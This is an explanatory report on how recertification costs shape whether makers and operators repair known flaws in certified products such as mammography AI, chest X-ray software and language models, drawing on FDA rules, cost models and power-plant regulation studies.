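# Recertification costs and the incentive to leave known flaws in deployed AI models

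## How approval attaches to one version of a system

Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an accredited body, that a particular version of a product meets set requirements. Medical device regulators call it clearance or approval, and in cryptography it is usually called validation. Because the finding covers only one version, a maker who changes the product may have to repeat tests, documents or reviews before selling the new version. Repeating them is called revalidation, or recertification when an outside body must approve the result. Change control is the set of rules for who must test, record, report or approve a change before anyone uses it. Revalidation takes time and money even when the change is a repair, so it could give makers and operators a reason to keep a version in service after learning that it is flawed. The problem can arise with medical AI, aircraft, voting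 machines, cryptographic software and language models built into companies' products.

Transpara, a breast-screening product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores each mammography examination from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of it on 117,709 past examinations from Norway's screening programme, in which radiologists had found 737 cancers. The older version, 1.7, gave the top score to 642 of these cancers, and the newer one, 2.1, to 689. For example, version 1.7 scored a four-millimetre tumour in a 53-year-old woman at 5, while version 2.1 scored it at 10. The newer version may be better at detecting suspicious asymmetries in particular, though this is based on only 11 cancers.

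Radiologists had caught all 737 without the software, so these low scores did no harm. But suppose a clinic relies on version 1.7 to choose which mammograms get a second reader. The MASAI trial, a randomised trial in Malmö, used scores this way, with one radiologist reading examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two reading those that scored 10. A low score on a real cancer then means that no second radiologist looks for it, so the clinic has good reason to want version 2.1. Whether and when it gets that version depends on the maker, a regulator, and the clinic's own willingness to start again with a version it has not tried.

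### What a certificate covers

The American clearance for the newer version shows how narrow such a finding is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) cleared "Transpara (2.1.0)" as a reading aid for physicians who interpret screening mammograms from compatible imaging systems, and warned them not to base decisions about a patient's care on the output alone. The finding therefore covers a version, a configuration (the equipment and settings around the software) and an intended use. A clinic would be outside the clearance, even with the same code, if it fed the software images from an incompatible machine or let it dismiss mammograms that no physician had read. The version number alone does not identify the clearance, because FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records another one for Transpara 2.1.0 in August 2026.

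Security certification can be stricter than the FDA, which asks for a new application only for some changes. The Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products. According to the CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a certificate for version 1.0 no longer applies once the product becomes 1.0.1, although the scheme has a separate procedure for accommodating changes.

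Approval is tied strictly to one version because the evidence comes from that version too. In the MASAI trial, reading with Transpara version 1.7 found 29% more cancers than standard double reading. Larsen and colleagues think version 2.1 might find even more, but it also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 examinations that had led to false alarms, compared with 774 for version 1.7. Nobody yet knows how many more healthy women a clinic would recall if it switched. The same problem arises with software for reading chest X-rays. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* that newer versions of two of the evaluated products were already on the market soon after the World Health Organization recommended such software for tuberculosis screening. A new version can even be a rather different product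 under the same name. At the hospital in *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, version 2 of one chest X-ray tool detected three types of lesion and version 3 detected nine.

### Changing code and retraining a model

How much of the old evidence still applies depends on the kind of change. Ordinary software consists largely of functions, separate pieces of code that call one another. An engineer who edits one function can list the others that call it or use its results, and rerun the tests for those to look for regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and fail in the new one.

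This tracing can miss problems. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes how an improvement to a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can make millions of machines insecure without any change to their cryptographic code. The new compiler removes protective steps from the cryptographic software because they appear to do no useful work. Still, tracing often makes a small fix fairly cheap to check.

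A neural network does not divide into separate functions. Its output depends on many numerical parameters acting together, and retraining can change all of them at once. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) gives the lack of separable functions as one reason traditional regression testing is not feasible for such models, and it reports regressions in text classifiers after even slight changes to the training process. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers retrained a clinical model on the same data as before. Predictions for individual patients changed, but the model's AUROC, a standard measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, did not.

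*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) supplies a way to count such changes. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Over N test cases, the negative flip rate is

NFR = (number of cases where the old answer was right and the new answer is wrong) / N

A positive flip is a case that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can stay the same while many individual results change. Something like this happened in the Norwegian data. If a top score counts as the right answer for a cancer, version 2.1 had 58 positive flips and 11 negative flips among the 737 cancers found at screening. Among another 200 cancers, found between screening rounds, it had 23 positive flips and 24 negative flips. The number it got right in this second group went from 90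 to 89, so someone who saw only the totals would miss that 47 results had changed.

Updates to large language models have the same effect. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had successive versions of Google's Gemini judge how relevant documents were to a search. In one update, 5.7% of the judgements that the older model had got right came out wrong; in another, 2.3% did. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covered six benchmarks and found no single signal that predicted which cases would get worse across all of them. Testers also tend to check the requirements that somebody has written down, but *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that large regressions were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated.

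Targeted tests catch some of the damage that repairs cause. *Alteron* (2026) compared four versions of a text classifier on altered inputs that should not have changed the answer, and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. The case for revalidation is that without it, some repairs would do damage that no headline score reveals.

One reason to keep a version unchanged is that its old tests still describe the model in use. A locked model is an AI model whose parameters do not change after approval unless the maker releases a new version. Customers can get much the same stability without a regulator by using a pinned version, a dated model or software version that they keep calling by name so that its behaviour does not change without notice. In either case, the old tests may no longer reflect the work the model does. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) explain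 in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that scanners, patients and diseases change, and a model that stays the same can get worse at its job.

*Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of bleeding in the brain that Oslo University Hospital built for itself and that its doctors were free to retrain. The hospital ran it for three months, with a notice on its images that it was not approved for clinical use. Retraining it with 40 additional scans that radiologists had annotated raised the share of bleeds it detected among incoming patients from 83.1% to 90.3%. This may overstate the improvement, since the test appears to include every bleed found during the trial, and so perhaps the 40 used for training. On a separate, reserved set, the new version detected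 one more bleed out of 70, and false alarms rose from 9 to 15 out of 150.

### Four costs and who pays them

People who speak of the cost of recertification often run together four things that fall on different parties.

The maker pays for engineering and testing. For Transpara 2.1.0, ScreenPoint assembled 10,207 examinations from seven EU countries and the United States, including 1,350 with biopsy-proven cancer. It assembled another set to test a new feature that compares an examination with earlier ones. A careful company would do some of this work even if no regulator required it, so only the additional work is a cost of certification.

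Outside review then adds delay. The FDA (2024) received the application for version 2.1.0 on 25 June 2024 and decided on 25 November, five months later. For version 1.7.2 the FDA (2022) had taken just under three months. These periods include more than reviewing time. The letter for 2.1.0 lists a submission dated 25 October, so the company was probably answering questions for part of the period. The maker pays the fees and loses sales, and the delay also affects patients and clinics. Under the Common Criteria the vendor also hires and pays the laboratory, and *Assurance and Sustainability* estimates that initial certification takes several million euros and several years for a start-up with a cryptographic hardware device. Recertifying after a small patch may cost much less.

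Customers also have their own acceptance tests. Tuberculosis programmes use X-ray software to decide who gets a laboratory test, and each programme must choose the score above which people are tested. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared two versions on images from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. At the threshold that suited the old version, the new version would have sent 36.4% more people for testing and found 6.7% more tuberculosis. With a new threshold, the two versions performed about equally well.

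An update can also make a system miss more cases at the same threshold. In a South African study, *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) found that at a threshold of 40, version 6 of a rival product detected 88.9% of confirmed cases and version 7 only 66.7%, although their overall accuracy was similar. Makers treat the details of their changes as proprietary, so a programme cannot easily tell which updates are harmless without testing them at its own expense.

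Installing the repair is the last expense, and it can be large even when the repair is software. In the United States, patients with 465,000 St Jude pacemakers needed to visit a hospital to get a security update, because the update carried a small risk of making the device fail. These visits take up patients' and hospital staff's time, regardless of who pays for them.

A faster regulator would shorten the review but would not help a tuberculosis programme that has to find its threshold again, or a patient with a pacemaker. The split also matters for incentives. *Assurance and Sustainability* argues that systems often fail because one party pays for protection while another carries the risk.

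### Known flaws and the four choices

A known flaw is a defect, weakness or harmful behaviour that the maker or operator is aware of and has not repaired. In statistical software, an error rate is not by itself a defect, because a regulator who clears such a product accepts that it will make errors. Version 1.7 of Transpara, for example, gave less than the top score to 95 of the 737 cancers. Arguably, errors become a defect when somebody can identify a kind of case that the product gets wrong and that a feasible repair would get right.

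Whoever learns of a flaw has four choices:

- repair it now, and pay for revalidation straight away;
- save the repair for a later release, so that several changes share one round of testing and review;
- use a workaround, a measure that limits the flaw's harm without repairing it, such as a filter, a warning or an operating restriction;
- do nothing.

The maker and the operator face this choice separately. A clinic cannot retrain Transpara, so it can repair the flaw only by installing the maker's repaired version. As a workaround, it could keep version 1.7 and give a second reader every examination that scores 8 or more, instead of only those that score 10. Based on the Norwegian figures, this would send 63 of the 95 cancers to a second reader, but it would increase second readings from 11,963 to 37,600. The newer version sends 47 more cancers to a second reader than the old one does, with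 12,605 second readings. The most extreme operating restriction is to stop using the product until a repair arrives.

Leaving a flaw unrepaired is sometimes right, if the flaw is trivial or the repair looks riskier than the flaw. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has decided against a repair or is saving it for a later release, at least until that release comes out.

### Telling revalidation cost from other reasons for delay

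A long gap between discovering a flaw and repairing it does not show that the cost of revalidation led people to put off a repair they would otherwise have made. The engineers may not know how to fix the flaw, the maker may be short of money or have heard too few complaints to care, or customers may not have installed a finished repair. The maker may also fear a regression, in which case some of the delay is time well spent checking whether the repair does harm.

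To attribute a delay to revalidation cost, an investigator needs to know when the maker or operator knew of the flaw, when a working repair existed, and when the repair reached users. The investigator also needs to show that the rules or contracts of the time required revalidation for the repair, and that the cost of revalidation caused the delay. The best evidence is a document from the time in which the decision-makers give the cost or delay of revalidation as their reason. A good comparison can also help, for instance if the same maker ships similar repairs sooner where it needs no approval, or if delays shrink after a regulator relaxes a rule and little else changes. Explanations given afterwards deserve less weight, especially from a company that wants lighter rules or faces a lawsuit. A low rate of updates alone is even weaker evidence.

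González and colleagues argue that updates to medical AI were rare because re-approval was slow and expensive, and they cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. They may well be right about the cause. In Europe, of 35 approval bodies on one list in July 2023, seven offered an audit within a year. But their article also gives other obstacles. Privacy law may have put the original training data out of reach, retraining may demand too much computing, and no rule sets when an update is due or who should notice that it is. Many products were also too new to have deteriorated much. Any of these factors could have contributed to the 2% figure.

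Transpara's history is no more conclusive. Almost 28 months separate the American clearances of versions 1.7.2 and 2.1.0. The application for 2.1.0 was pending for five of those months. The clearance documents do not show when during the rest ScreenPoint had a better model ready, or whether the prospect of another application delayed it. The Oslo team, which had no approval to seek, retrained its detector during a three-month trial. But nobody was supposed to rely on that detector, so the team could skip tests that a company selling to clinics would want to run even if it needed no approval.

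## When leaving a flaw in place is the cheaper choice

Suppose a maker has written a repair for a known flaw and the operator must decide whether to install it. Installing it means paying for revalidation, and leaving the flaw alone means bearing its harm for as long as the product stays in service. The repair pays for the operator if

h × T > C + R

where h is the harm that the operator bears each year from the flaw, T is the number of years of service left, C is the cost of revalidation, and R is the expected cost of new faults that the repair brings in.

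All dollar figures from here until the discussion of power plants are invented. Suppose the flaw costs the operator $50,000 a year in staff time and complaints, the product has five years left, and revalidation costs $400,000. Over those five years the flaw will cost $250,000, which is less than revalidation alone, so the operator saves money by leaving it, even if the repair is certain to work. If revalidation cost $100,000 and R were $50,000, the repair would save money.

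The operator's h leaves out harm to other people. If the flaw also does $150,000 of harm a year to patients or customers, the total damage over five years is $1 million, and the repair is worthwhile for society even at $400,000, unless R is large. New faults may hurt other people too, so R can also be larger for society than for the operator. The person deciding may also be planning for a shorter period than the product's life. In *Strategically Holding Back Bugs and Patches*, Vasek and Castellucci give the example of a start-up developer who leaves a bug alone because nobody is likely to exploit it before the developer changes jobs.

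A repair may also fail the first time. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) studied vulnerabilities in open-source software that took more than one patch to fix. If one attempt in five fails and each attempt needs its own revalidation, the expected cost of the repair rises from $400,000 to $500,000.

### Saving up repairs

Most products have more than one flaw. An operator who expects to find more can hold back finished repairs and revalidate them together. Suppose flaws appear at a steady rate of L a year, each costs the operator h a year until a release repairs it, and every release costs C regardless of how many repairs it contains.

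With t years between releases, the operator pays C/t a year for revalidation. Each interval brings L·t new flaws. Some appear just after a release and wait for almost the whole interval, while others appear just before the next release and hardly wait at all, so the average wait is t/2. The harm in one interval is therefore L·t × h × t/2. Dividing by t gives the harm per year, and the total yearly cost is

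C/t + L·h·t/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

t = √(2C / (L·h))

Stock managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder goods when every delivery carries a fixed charge.

With C = $400,000, L = 6 and h = $50,000, the operator's best interval between revalidations is about 1.6 years, and a flaw stays in place for about 0.8 years on average. The operator then spends about $245,000 a year on revalidation and bears the same amount in harm. The interval and the average time a flaw stays in place vary with the square root of C, so cutting C by three quarters, to $100,000, halves both.

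If each flaw does four times as much harm to society as a whole as it does to the operator, the best interval for society is about 0.8 years, half as long as the operator waits. Total harm is then about $980,000 a year instead of $490,000, but society spends $245,000 a year less on releases. The net loss is $245,000 a year, which raises the total cost to a quarter above its minimum. A large gap between private and social harm therefore does only moderate damage in this model, because the operator eventually repairs every flaw. The gap can do much more damage in the case of a single flaw, which the operator may never repair.

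Review time makes users wait longer for each repair, but it doesn't change the best interval between releases, because the extra harm is the same however often the operator releases. If approval takes five months, as it did for Transpara 2.1.0, the average wait in the example rises from 0.8 to 1.2 years.

### Severe flaws and attackers

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally harmful and that each repair is ready as soon as the flaw appears. It also assumes that ten changes cost no more to revalidate than one. If reviewers charge for each change, the operator gains less by batching repairs. A large batch can also make it harder to tell which repair caused a regression.

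A severe flaw should not wait for the next planned release. If that release is 0.8 years away, an extra release costing $400,000 pays for itself if the flaw costs the operator more than about $490,000 a year. The case for an extra release is stronger if it can include other finished repairs.

Attackers are a bigger problem for the model, because it treats harm as constant over time. A security flaw may do no harm for months and then a great deal in a week, once someone learns to exploit it. Holding back a finished repair can even help attackers find the flaw. Barth, Li and colleagues point out in *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) that many open-source projects put security fixes in public code before shipping them to users. Using Firefox as their example, they showed how an attacker could search for these fixes with the information attached to code changes. If a flaw does more harm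 the longer its repair waits, the best interval is shorter than the formula gives.

### Thresholds for review

Many rules require review only for changes above a certain size or importance. This exempts trivial changes but also gives operators a reason to keep their changes below the threshold.

Suppose a flaw will cost the operator $600,000 over the product's remaining life, and repairing it requires a full review that costs $400,000. If the repair were the only option, it would be worth making, because it would save the operator $200,000. But a filter that prevents 60% of the harm falls below the threshold for full review and costs only $20,000 to test, so it saves the operator $340,000. Once the filter is in place, the remaining harm is $240,000, which is less than the cost of the review, so the filter permanently replaces the repair.

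We should therefore expect changes to cluster just below a threshold, as operators shrink or split some repairs. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) gives an example from housing. In many American states, new houses must meet certain safety or energy standards, and people who remodel an old house may keep enough of it standing to avoid those standards.

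The incentive to leave a flaw in place is stronger if a repair large enough to trigger recertification also subjects the model to new requirements. This can happen under grandfathering, which exempts products already in use from new rules, often only until someone changes them significantly. The first significant repair then costs the price of the review plus the work needed to meet the new rules. Some AI laws treat older systems this way.

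### Patch timing and the case for waiting

So far R has been a fixed number, but more testing before release can reduce it. The flaw stays in the deployed model during that testing, so the operator should stop when another week of tests would prevent less damage than another week of exposure to the flaw would cause.

If one more week of tests would cut the chance of a $200,000 regression from 10% to 5%, that week is worth $10,000. A flaw that costs $50,000 a year does about $1,000 of harm in a week, so the testing should continue. But if attackers were already using the flaw to do $50,000 of damage a week, the repair should go out at once.

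Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a fuller model, in which vulnerability discoveries cluster shortly after a product's release and vary in frequency over time. The model adds the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and verifying a patch, and finds the release time that minimizes the total, which is not always the earliest one. But that time depends on the rate of attacks and the chance of a bad patch, and a maker may have only rough guesses for both.

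Makers also leave flaws unfixed for reasons that have little to do with testing or approval, and Vasek and Castellucci collect several examples. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, which it was not, because Microsoft deliberately copied the mistake from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, to stay compatible with it. Correcting it now would disrupt too many other things. Some cryptography libraries still allow 512-bit RSA keys, which are far too short to be secure, because developers use them in tests. Browser makers know that websites can track visitors through a security feature, and they propose to fix this if somebody starts exploiting it. Makers of cheap phones and home routers may leave security bugs in place so that customers buy new devices, though it is unclear whether they do this deliberately.

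The Excel case is perhaps the closest to revalidation, since people who rely on old spreadsheets would have to check them again. But none of these explanations involves a regulator's approval, so making approval cheaper would not remove the reasons for delay.

Publicity can change whether a maker repairs a flaw. Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, publicly used security flaws in St Jude's pacemakers against the company. Vasek and Castellucci think the maker might not have repaired the flaws if it had learned of them privately, because the impact was low and the repair expensive. A public scandal raises the maker's own h, because harm to patients now reduces its sales and damages its reputation. It can also lead to a repair that isn't worthwhile, and Vasek and Castellucci suggest the strain on hospitals in this case was perhaps unnecessary.

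### Power plants under New Source Review

The best measurements of how a threshold and grandfathering work together come from American air pollution law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set standards for new plants and exempted existing ones, because lawmakers expected clean new plants to gradually replace them. Amendments in 1977 effectively required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. They also created New Source Review, under which an old plant loses its exemption if the owner makes a major modification that increases emissions. Routine maintenance does not count as a major modification, but regulators and owners have argued for decades about what qualifies as routine.

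Owners had built coal plants to last 30 to 40 years. By the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air*, refurbishing an old plant to keep it running efficiently had become more attractive than building a new one with costly pollution controls.

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) explains why stricter standards for new machines lead owners to keep old ones longer. An owner keeps a machine until maintaining it costs as much as it earns, and stricter standards make replacing it more expensive. If newer machines are much cleaner, a tougher standard can increase total pollution for some years. New Source Review also discourages owners from improving the plants they keep.

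In 2000, for example, the Michigan utility Detroit Edison proposed to replace failing turbine blades at one of its plants with a newer design that would have made the plant more reliable and fuel-efficient. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that this was a major modification. As Bushnell and Wolfram recount, the company eventually agreed to keep the plant's output at its earlier level, giving up part of the benefit. In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the matter with a rule that treated replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in a year. The threshold was so high that replacements had almost no risk of triggering a review, but a federal appeals court later struck the rule down.

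#### Evidence from New York

In *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, List, Millimet and McHone (2004) examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and more than 2,200 about closing them in New York State from 1980 to 1990. New Source Review is stricter in counties that fail national air quality standards, so they used a county's status as a stand-in for strictness and used a matching method to compare similar plants. They found that the rule discouraged modifications and did little to hasten the closure of dirty plants.

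This is the pattern the threshold model predicts, but the study did not measure emissions. Counties with bad air also tend to differ from others in their amount of industry and the other regulations that apply to them. Matching can account for these differences only if the researchers have data on them.

#### Evidence from enforcement

Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, studied what happened when the government began to enforce the rule more strictly. They found that coal plants at risk of losing their exemption invested less, but they found no discernible effect on the plants' other inputs or on emissions.

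Bushnell and Wolfram's 2006 draft describes a way to measure this. In 1998 the EPA demanded information from several utilities about past work on their plants, and in November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven companies. By the end of 2002 the Bush administration had signalled that it would relax enforcement. Plants that already had scrubbers had much less to lose from a review, because scrubbers were the most expensive equipment a review could require. So they used plants with scrubbers as a control group and compared changes in spending there with changes at plants without them, using data on 329 coal plants.

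The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison used. Plants without scrubbers were older and smaller, and their investment had followed a different trend before 1998. In the simplest comparison, they invested slightly more than the control group during the enforcement period, though the difference was not statistically significant. The draft then adjusts for age and size and excludes plants that had joined a sulphur trading scheme early, after which the two groups have similar trends up to 1998. On this comparison, plants at risk cut capital spending by 6.1% between 1998 and 2002 relative to the control group. That estimate also corrects for the possibility that a plant's output and spending affect each other. Without the correction, the fall was slightly smaller and no longer significant.

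Some evidence suggests that owners caught up on investment after 2002, though this result was less robust. If they did, they had postponed some projects rather than abandoned them, much as an operator does when saving up repairs.

The draft found no evidence that fuel efficiency got worse at the plants at risk. Its estimates for operating and maintenance spending were mostly too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but they were negative and about as large as those for capital, so they don't show that owners kept up maintenance as before.

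#### Older plants and pollution

Keeping old plants does not always increase pollution. The National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) describes two earlier studies of power plants with different conclusions. Maloney and Brady found that regulation had raised the age of the industry's plants and equipment by 25%, and concluded that it had also increased sulphur dioxide emissions. Nelson and colleagues found a similar increase in age, of 23%, but no increase in emissions, because the older plants in their data were not significantly dirtier than the newer ones.

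Likewise, counting old software versions still in service does not measure the harm from delayed repairs, because a newer version may be no better for its users.

### From power plants to software

A scrubber can cost 30% as much as the whole power plant, and an owner who triggers New Source Review has to meet a stricter standard than before. In ordinary revalidation, a maker usually has to show that the changed product still meets the same standard. The power plant evidence is therefore more relevant to grandfathering than to cases like a hospital repeating its tests after an update.

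The projects that owners gave up were mostly upgrades and replacements rather than repairs of known flaws, so we cannot use the 6.1% fall in capital spending to estimate how many software flaws would go unrepaired under a similar rule. Unlike power companies, software makers can apply one approved repair to thousands of copies, so the cost per copy may be tiny. This helps less if every customer has to run its own acceptance tests.

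The effects of delay and uncertainty probably carry over to AI models. The National Research Council notes that slow or unpredictable permits could by themselves strongly discourage investment, perhaps especially outside the electricity industry. The 1999 lawsuits concerned work going back 15 to 20 years, and the owners said they had regarded some of it as routine. A software maker who cannot tell whether a repair counts as significant may likewise leave the flaw in place, even if a review would have been cheap.

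Researchers might be able to get better evidence for software than for power plants. The National Research Council points out that nobody can observe the projects that New Source Review discouraged, and that companies that want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate them. But most software companies keep an internal record of known bugs. An investigator with access to those records could look for repairs that engineers finished but the company didn't release, and check what reasons people gave at the time.

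## AI medical devices: how often cleared models are retrained

The FDA publishes a summary of nearly every AI device it authorises. These summaries are a poor substitute for a company's internal bug records, but researchers can use them to count the updates that went through a new review. Li, He and colleagues report in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) that more than 90% of the devices took a route called 510(k). On this route, a maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. For an updated device, the predicate is often the maker's own earlier version.

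### Which software changes need a new application

The maker initially decides whether a change needs a new 510(k). Regulations require one if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in what the device is for. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives non-binding advice on applying this rule. If a change needs a new clearance, the maker cannot sell the changed device until the FDA grants one. If not, the maker tests the change and keeps a record in its own files of why no application was necessary, which an FDA inspector can ask to see.

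A repair that only returns a device to the specification the FDA last cleared usually needs no new application, and the maker can just document it. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, laboratory software shortens the sample number "12345%678" to "12345", so results could be assigned to the wrong patient. The cleared specification already covered invalid characters like this one, so the maker can correct the code and document the change. Changes made solely for security usually need no new application either.

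Two other examples in the guidance concern nearly the same bug, in which a laboratory analyser merges new records with old ones. In one, a programmer made a coding error, and the maker only has to document the repair. In the other, the programmer followed a badly worded requirement, so the repair changes the specification and the maker must then answer questions about risk and performance. A new 510(k) is likely if the change could introduce a serious risk that the device does not already control, alters a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

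Both improvements and deteriorations in a device's performance can require a new application. If a maker changes a device to reduce a known risk or significantly improve patients' outcomes, the FDA considers a new application likely to be needed, whatever the answers to the other questions. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker improves the algorithm that an intensive care alarm uses to detect life-threatening heart rhythms. The maker has to apply because the new algorithm changes how many of those rhythms the alarm catches.

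Retraining a diagnostic model to catch cases it used to miss will nearly always fall under this rule. A maker might argue that retraining only restores a degraded model to its cleared accuracy, but none of the FDA's examples involves retraining, and the agency warns that even a complete rewrite with unchanged performance claims may need a new application. The repairs that matter most to patients therefore tend to face the most review, with good reason, because a change that can greatly improve detection can also greatly worsen it.

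The threshold can also give makers a reason to choose a better repair. In another of the agency's examples, a surgical robot stops when its position sensors give conflicting readings, sometimes unnecessarily. If the maker lets the instrument move further before stopping, the maker needs a new 510(k), even though its own analysis found the wider limit safe. If the maker keeps the limit and calculates the movement more accurately, the change does not count as altering a necessary safeguard.

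Makers have to compare each change with the last version the FDA cleared, so several small changes can together require a new application. Makers can still release minor repairs while a larger one is under review, as long as the minor repairs can be released independently.

### Fees and waiting times

From October 2026 to September 2027, a 510(k) application costs $28,653, about 10% more than the year before, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Small businesses pay $7,163. About half of applicants qualified as small businesses in fiscal 2025, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. The fee is probably small compared with the cost of gathering evidence, such as the examinations ScreenPoint assembled for Transpara 2.1.0.

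The wait for a decision may matter more. The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) gives an average of 141 days for applications received between October 2024 and September 2025, of which the FDA used 76 and the applicants about 66. In the radiology office the average was 150 days, and one application in five took more than 231. A few applications were still undecided, so the final averages will be slightly higher. Waits seem to be getting longer. MedTech Dive (2026) reported an analysis by the investment bank BTIG in which clearances in the first half of 2026 took about 156 days on average, about a week longer than a year earlier.

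The FDA's radiology office rarely refuses an application. It cleared 456 of the 461 applications it decided from that year, although makers withdrew another 18 and the FDA deleted 11. Makers presumably submit mainly what they expect the FDA to clear, so the high clearance rate does not show that any given retrained model would pass. All these figures also cover 510(k) applications in general, including those for entirely new products.

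### Six retrained devices out of 416

The 2% figure that González and colleagues cite for AI devices updated with new data comes from *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with the 521 approvals on the FDA's list of AI devices in October 2022 and added 46 later ones, up to July 2023, that named a device on the list as their predicate. They then grouped the 567 approvals into 416 devices. They counted an approval as an update if it and its predicate were both AI devices with the same manufacturer and FDA product code. They used software to match variant company names and find predicate numbers in the documents, and checked the results by hand.

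Makers had updated 101 of the 416 devices at least once. The documents reported retraining on new data for only six devices, and indicated the amount of data for only three of those. The maker of a prostate MRI tool reported training on 400 scans, and the maker of a breast cancer detector reported doubling its data. The maker of a heart ultrasound tool reported using 30% more training data, from three ultrasound devices and two clinical sites.

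The other 95 devices changed in various ways, some in more than one. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new prediction task, such as finding fractures in ankles and elbows as well as wrists. Twenty-one accepted new kinds of input, 13 had a different model design, and five had a new target population. Thirty-seven had changes unrelated to the model or its use, such as a new interface.

Many of the devices were too new to have had much chance of an update, so Wu and colleagues also estimated the share updated by a given age with the Kaplan–Meier method:

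share updated by age t = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each bracket stands for one age, up to t, at which d devices got their first update, out of the n that had reached that age without one. A device approved six months before the study ended therefore counts only towards the first six months. By this estimate, makers updated 20% of devices in some way within two years and 30% within four. They retrained 1.4% within two years, and that share levelled off at 1.7% after 2.4 years.

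#### What the count misses

This count includes an update only if it led to a new FDA approval, so it leaves out changes that a maker decided needed no application and documented internally. It therefore probably misses many bug fixes and some changes to models, but not many retrainings if makers followed the FDA's advice. It also misses an update if the maker moved the product to a different product code.

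The documents for an approved update don't always show whether the model was retrained. For 22 devices (21 in another passage of the paper), they used phrases like "additional algorithmic enhancements" without explaining the changes. If all 22 had involved retraining on new data, the total would be 28 devices, or just under 7%. Some of the new tasks and populations probably needed new training data too. But Wu and colleagues think most of the 101 updates expanded functions or marketing claims so much that they were really new devices, so the 20% figure overstates how often makers improve an existing model.

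The count is also becoming outdated, as the FDA's list had grown to 1,247 devices by mid-2025, more than twice as many as when the study began. Of the summaries Li and colleagues analysed, 66% mentioned a major change to the algorithm or a new software feature compared with the predicate. This figure does not show how often models are retrained, because the predicate may be another company's product and a new feature may not involve retraining. Repeating the original count would not show this reliably either, because makers can now have some future changes approved in advance, and retraining covered by that approval does not produce a new approval to count.

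### What retraining did to a chest X-ray model

A low rate of retraining is harmful only if locked models perform badly and retraining would help. A locked model can gradually get worse as conditions change, which is known as drift. It can also perform badly from the first day at a hospital unlike those that supplied its training data. Wu and colleagues note that a widely used model from the software company Epic, which predicts sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), performed much worse in a new hospital setting than initial reports had suggested.

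They also ran an experiment on the second problem, using models that detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The X-rays came from three American institutions: Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington. For each institution they trained five copies of a standard neural network, which differed only in their random starting point, and averaged their predictions. They tested each model on patients from the other two institutions, retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from one of those two, and tested it again at both that institution and the original one.

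They measured accuracy by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a random X-ray without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Trained at | Retrained on X-rays from | AUC at the new hospital, before → after | AUC at the original hospital, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Boston | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
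| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Boston | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Boston | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

Models performed worse at new hospitals than at the ones where they were trained. Wu and colleagues put the largest fall in AUC at 0.18, though their figures for the NIH model in Boston imply about 0.2. Retraining raised AUC at the new hospital in all six cases, by 0.075 on average, but AUC at the original hospital then fell by an average of 0.176. The loss was larger than the gain in every case except the NIH model in Boston.

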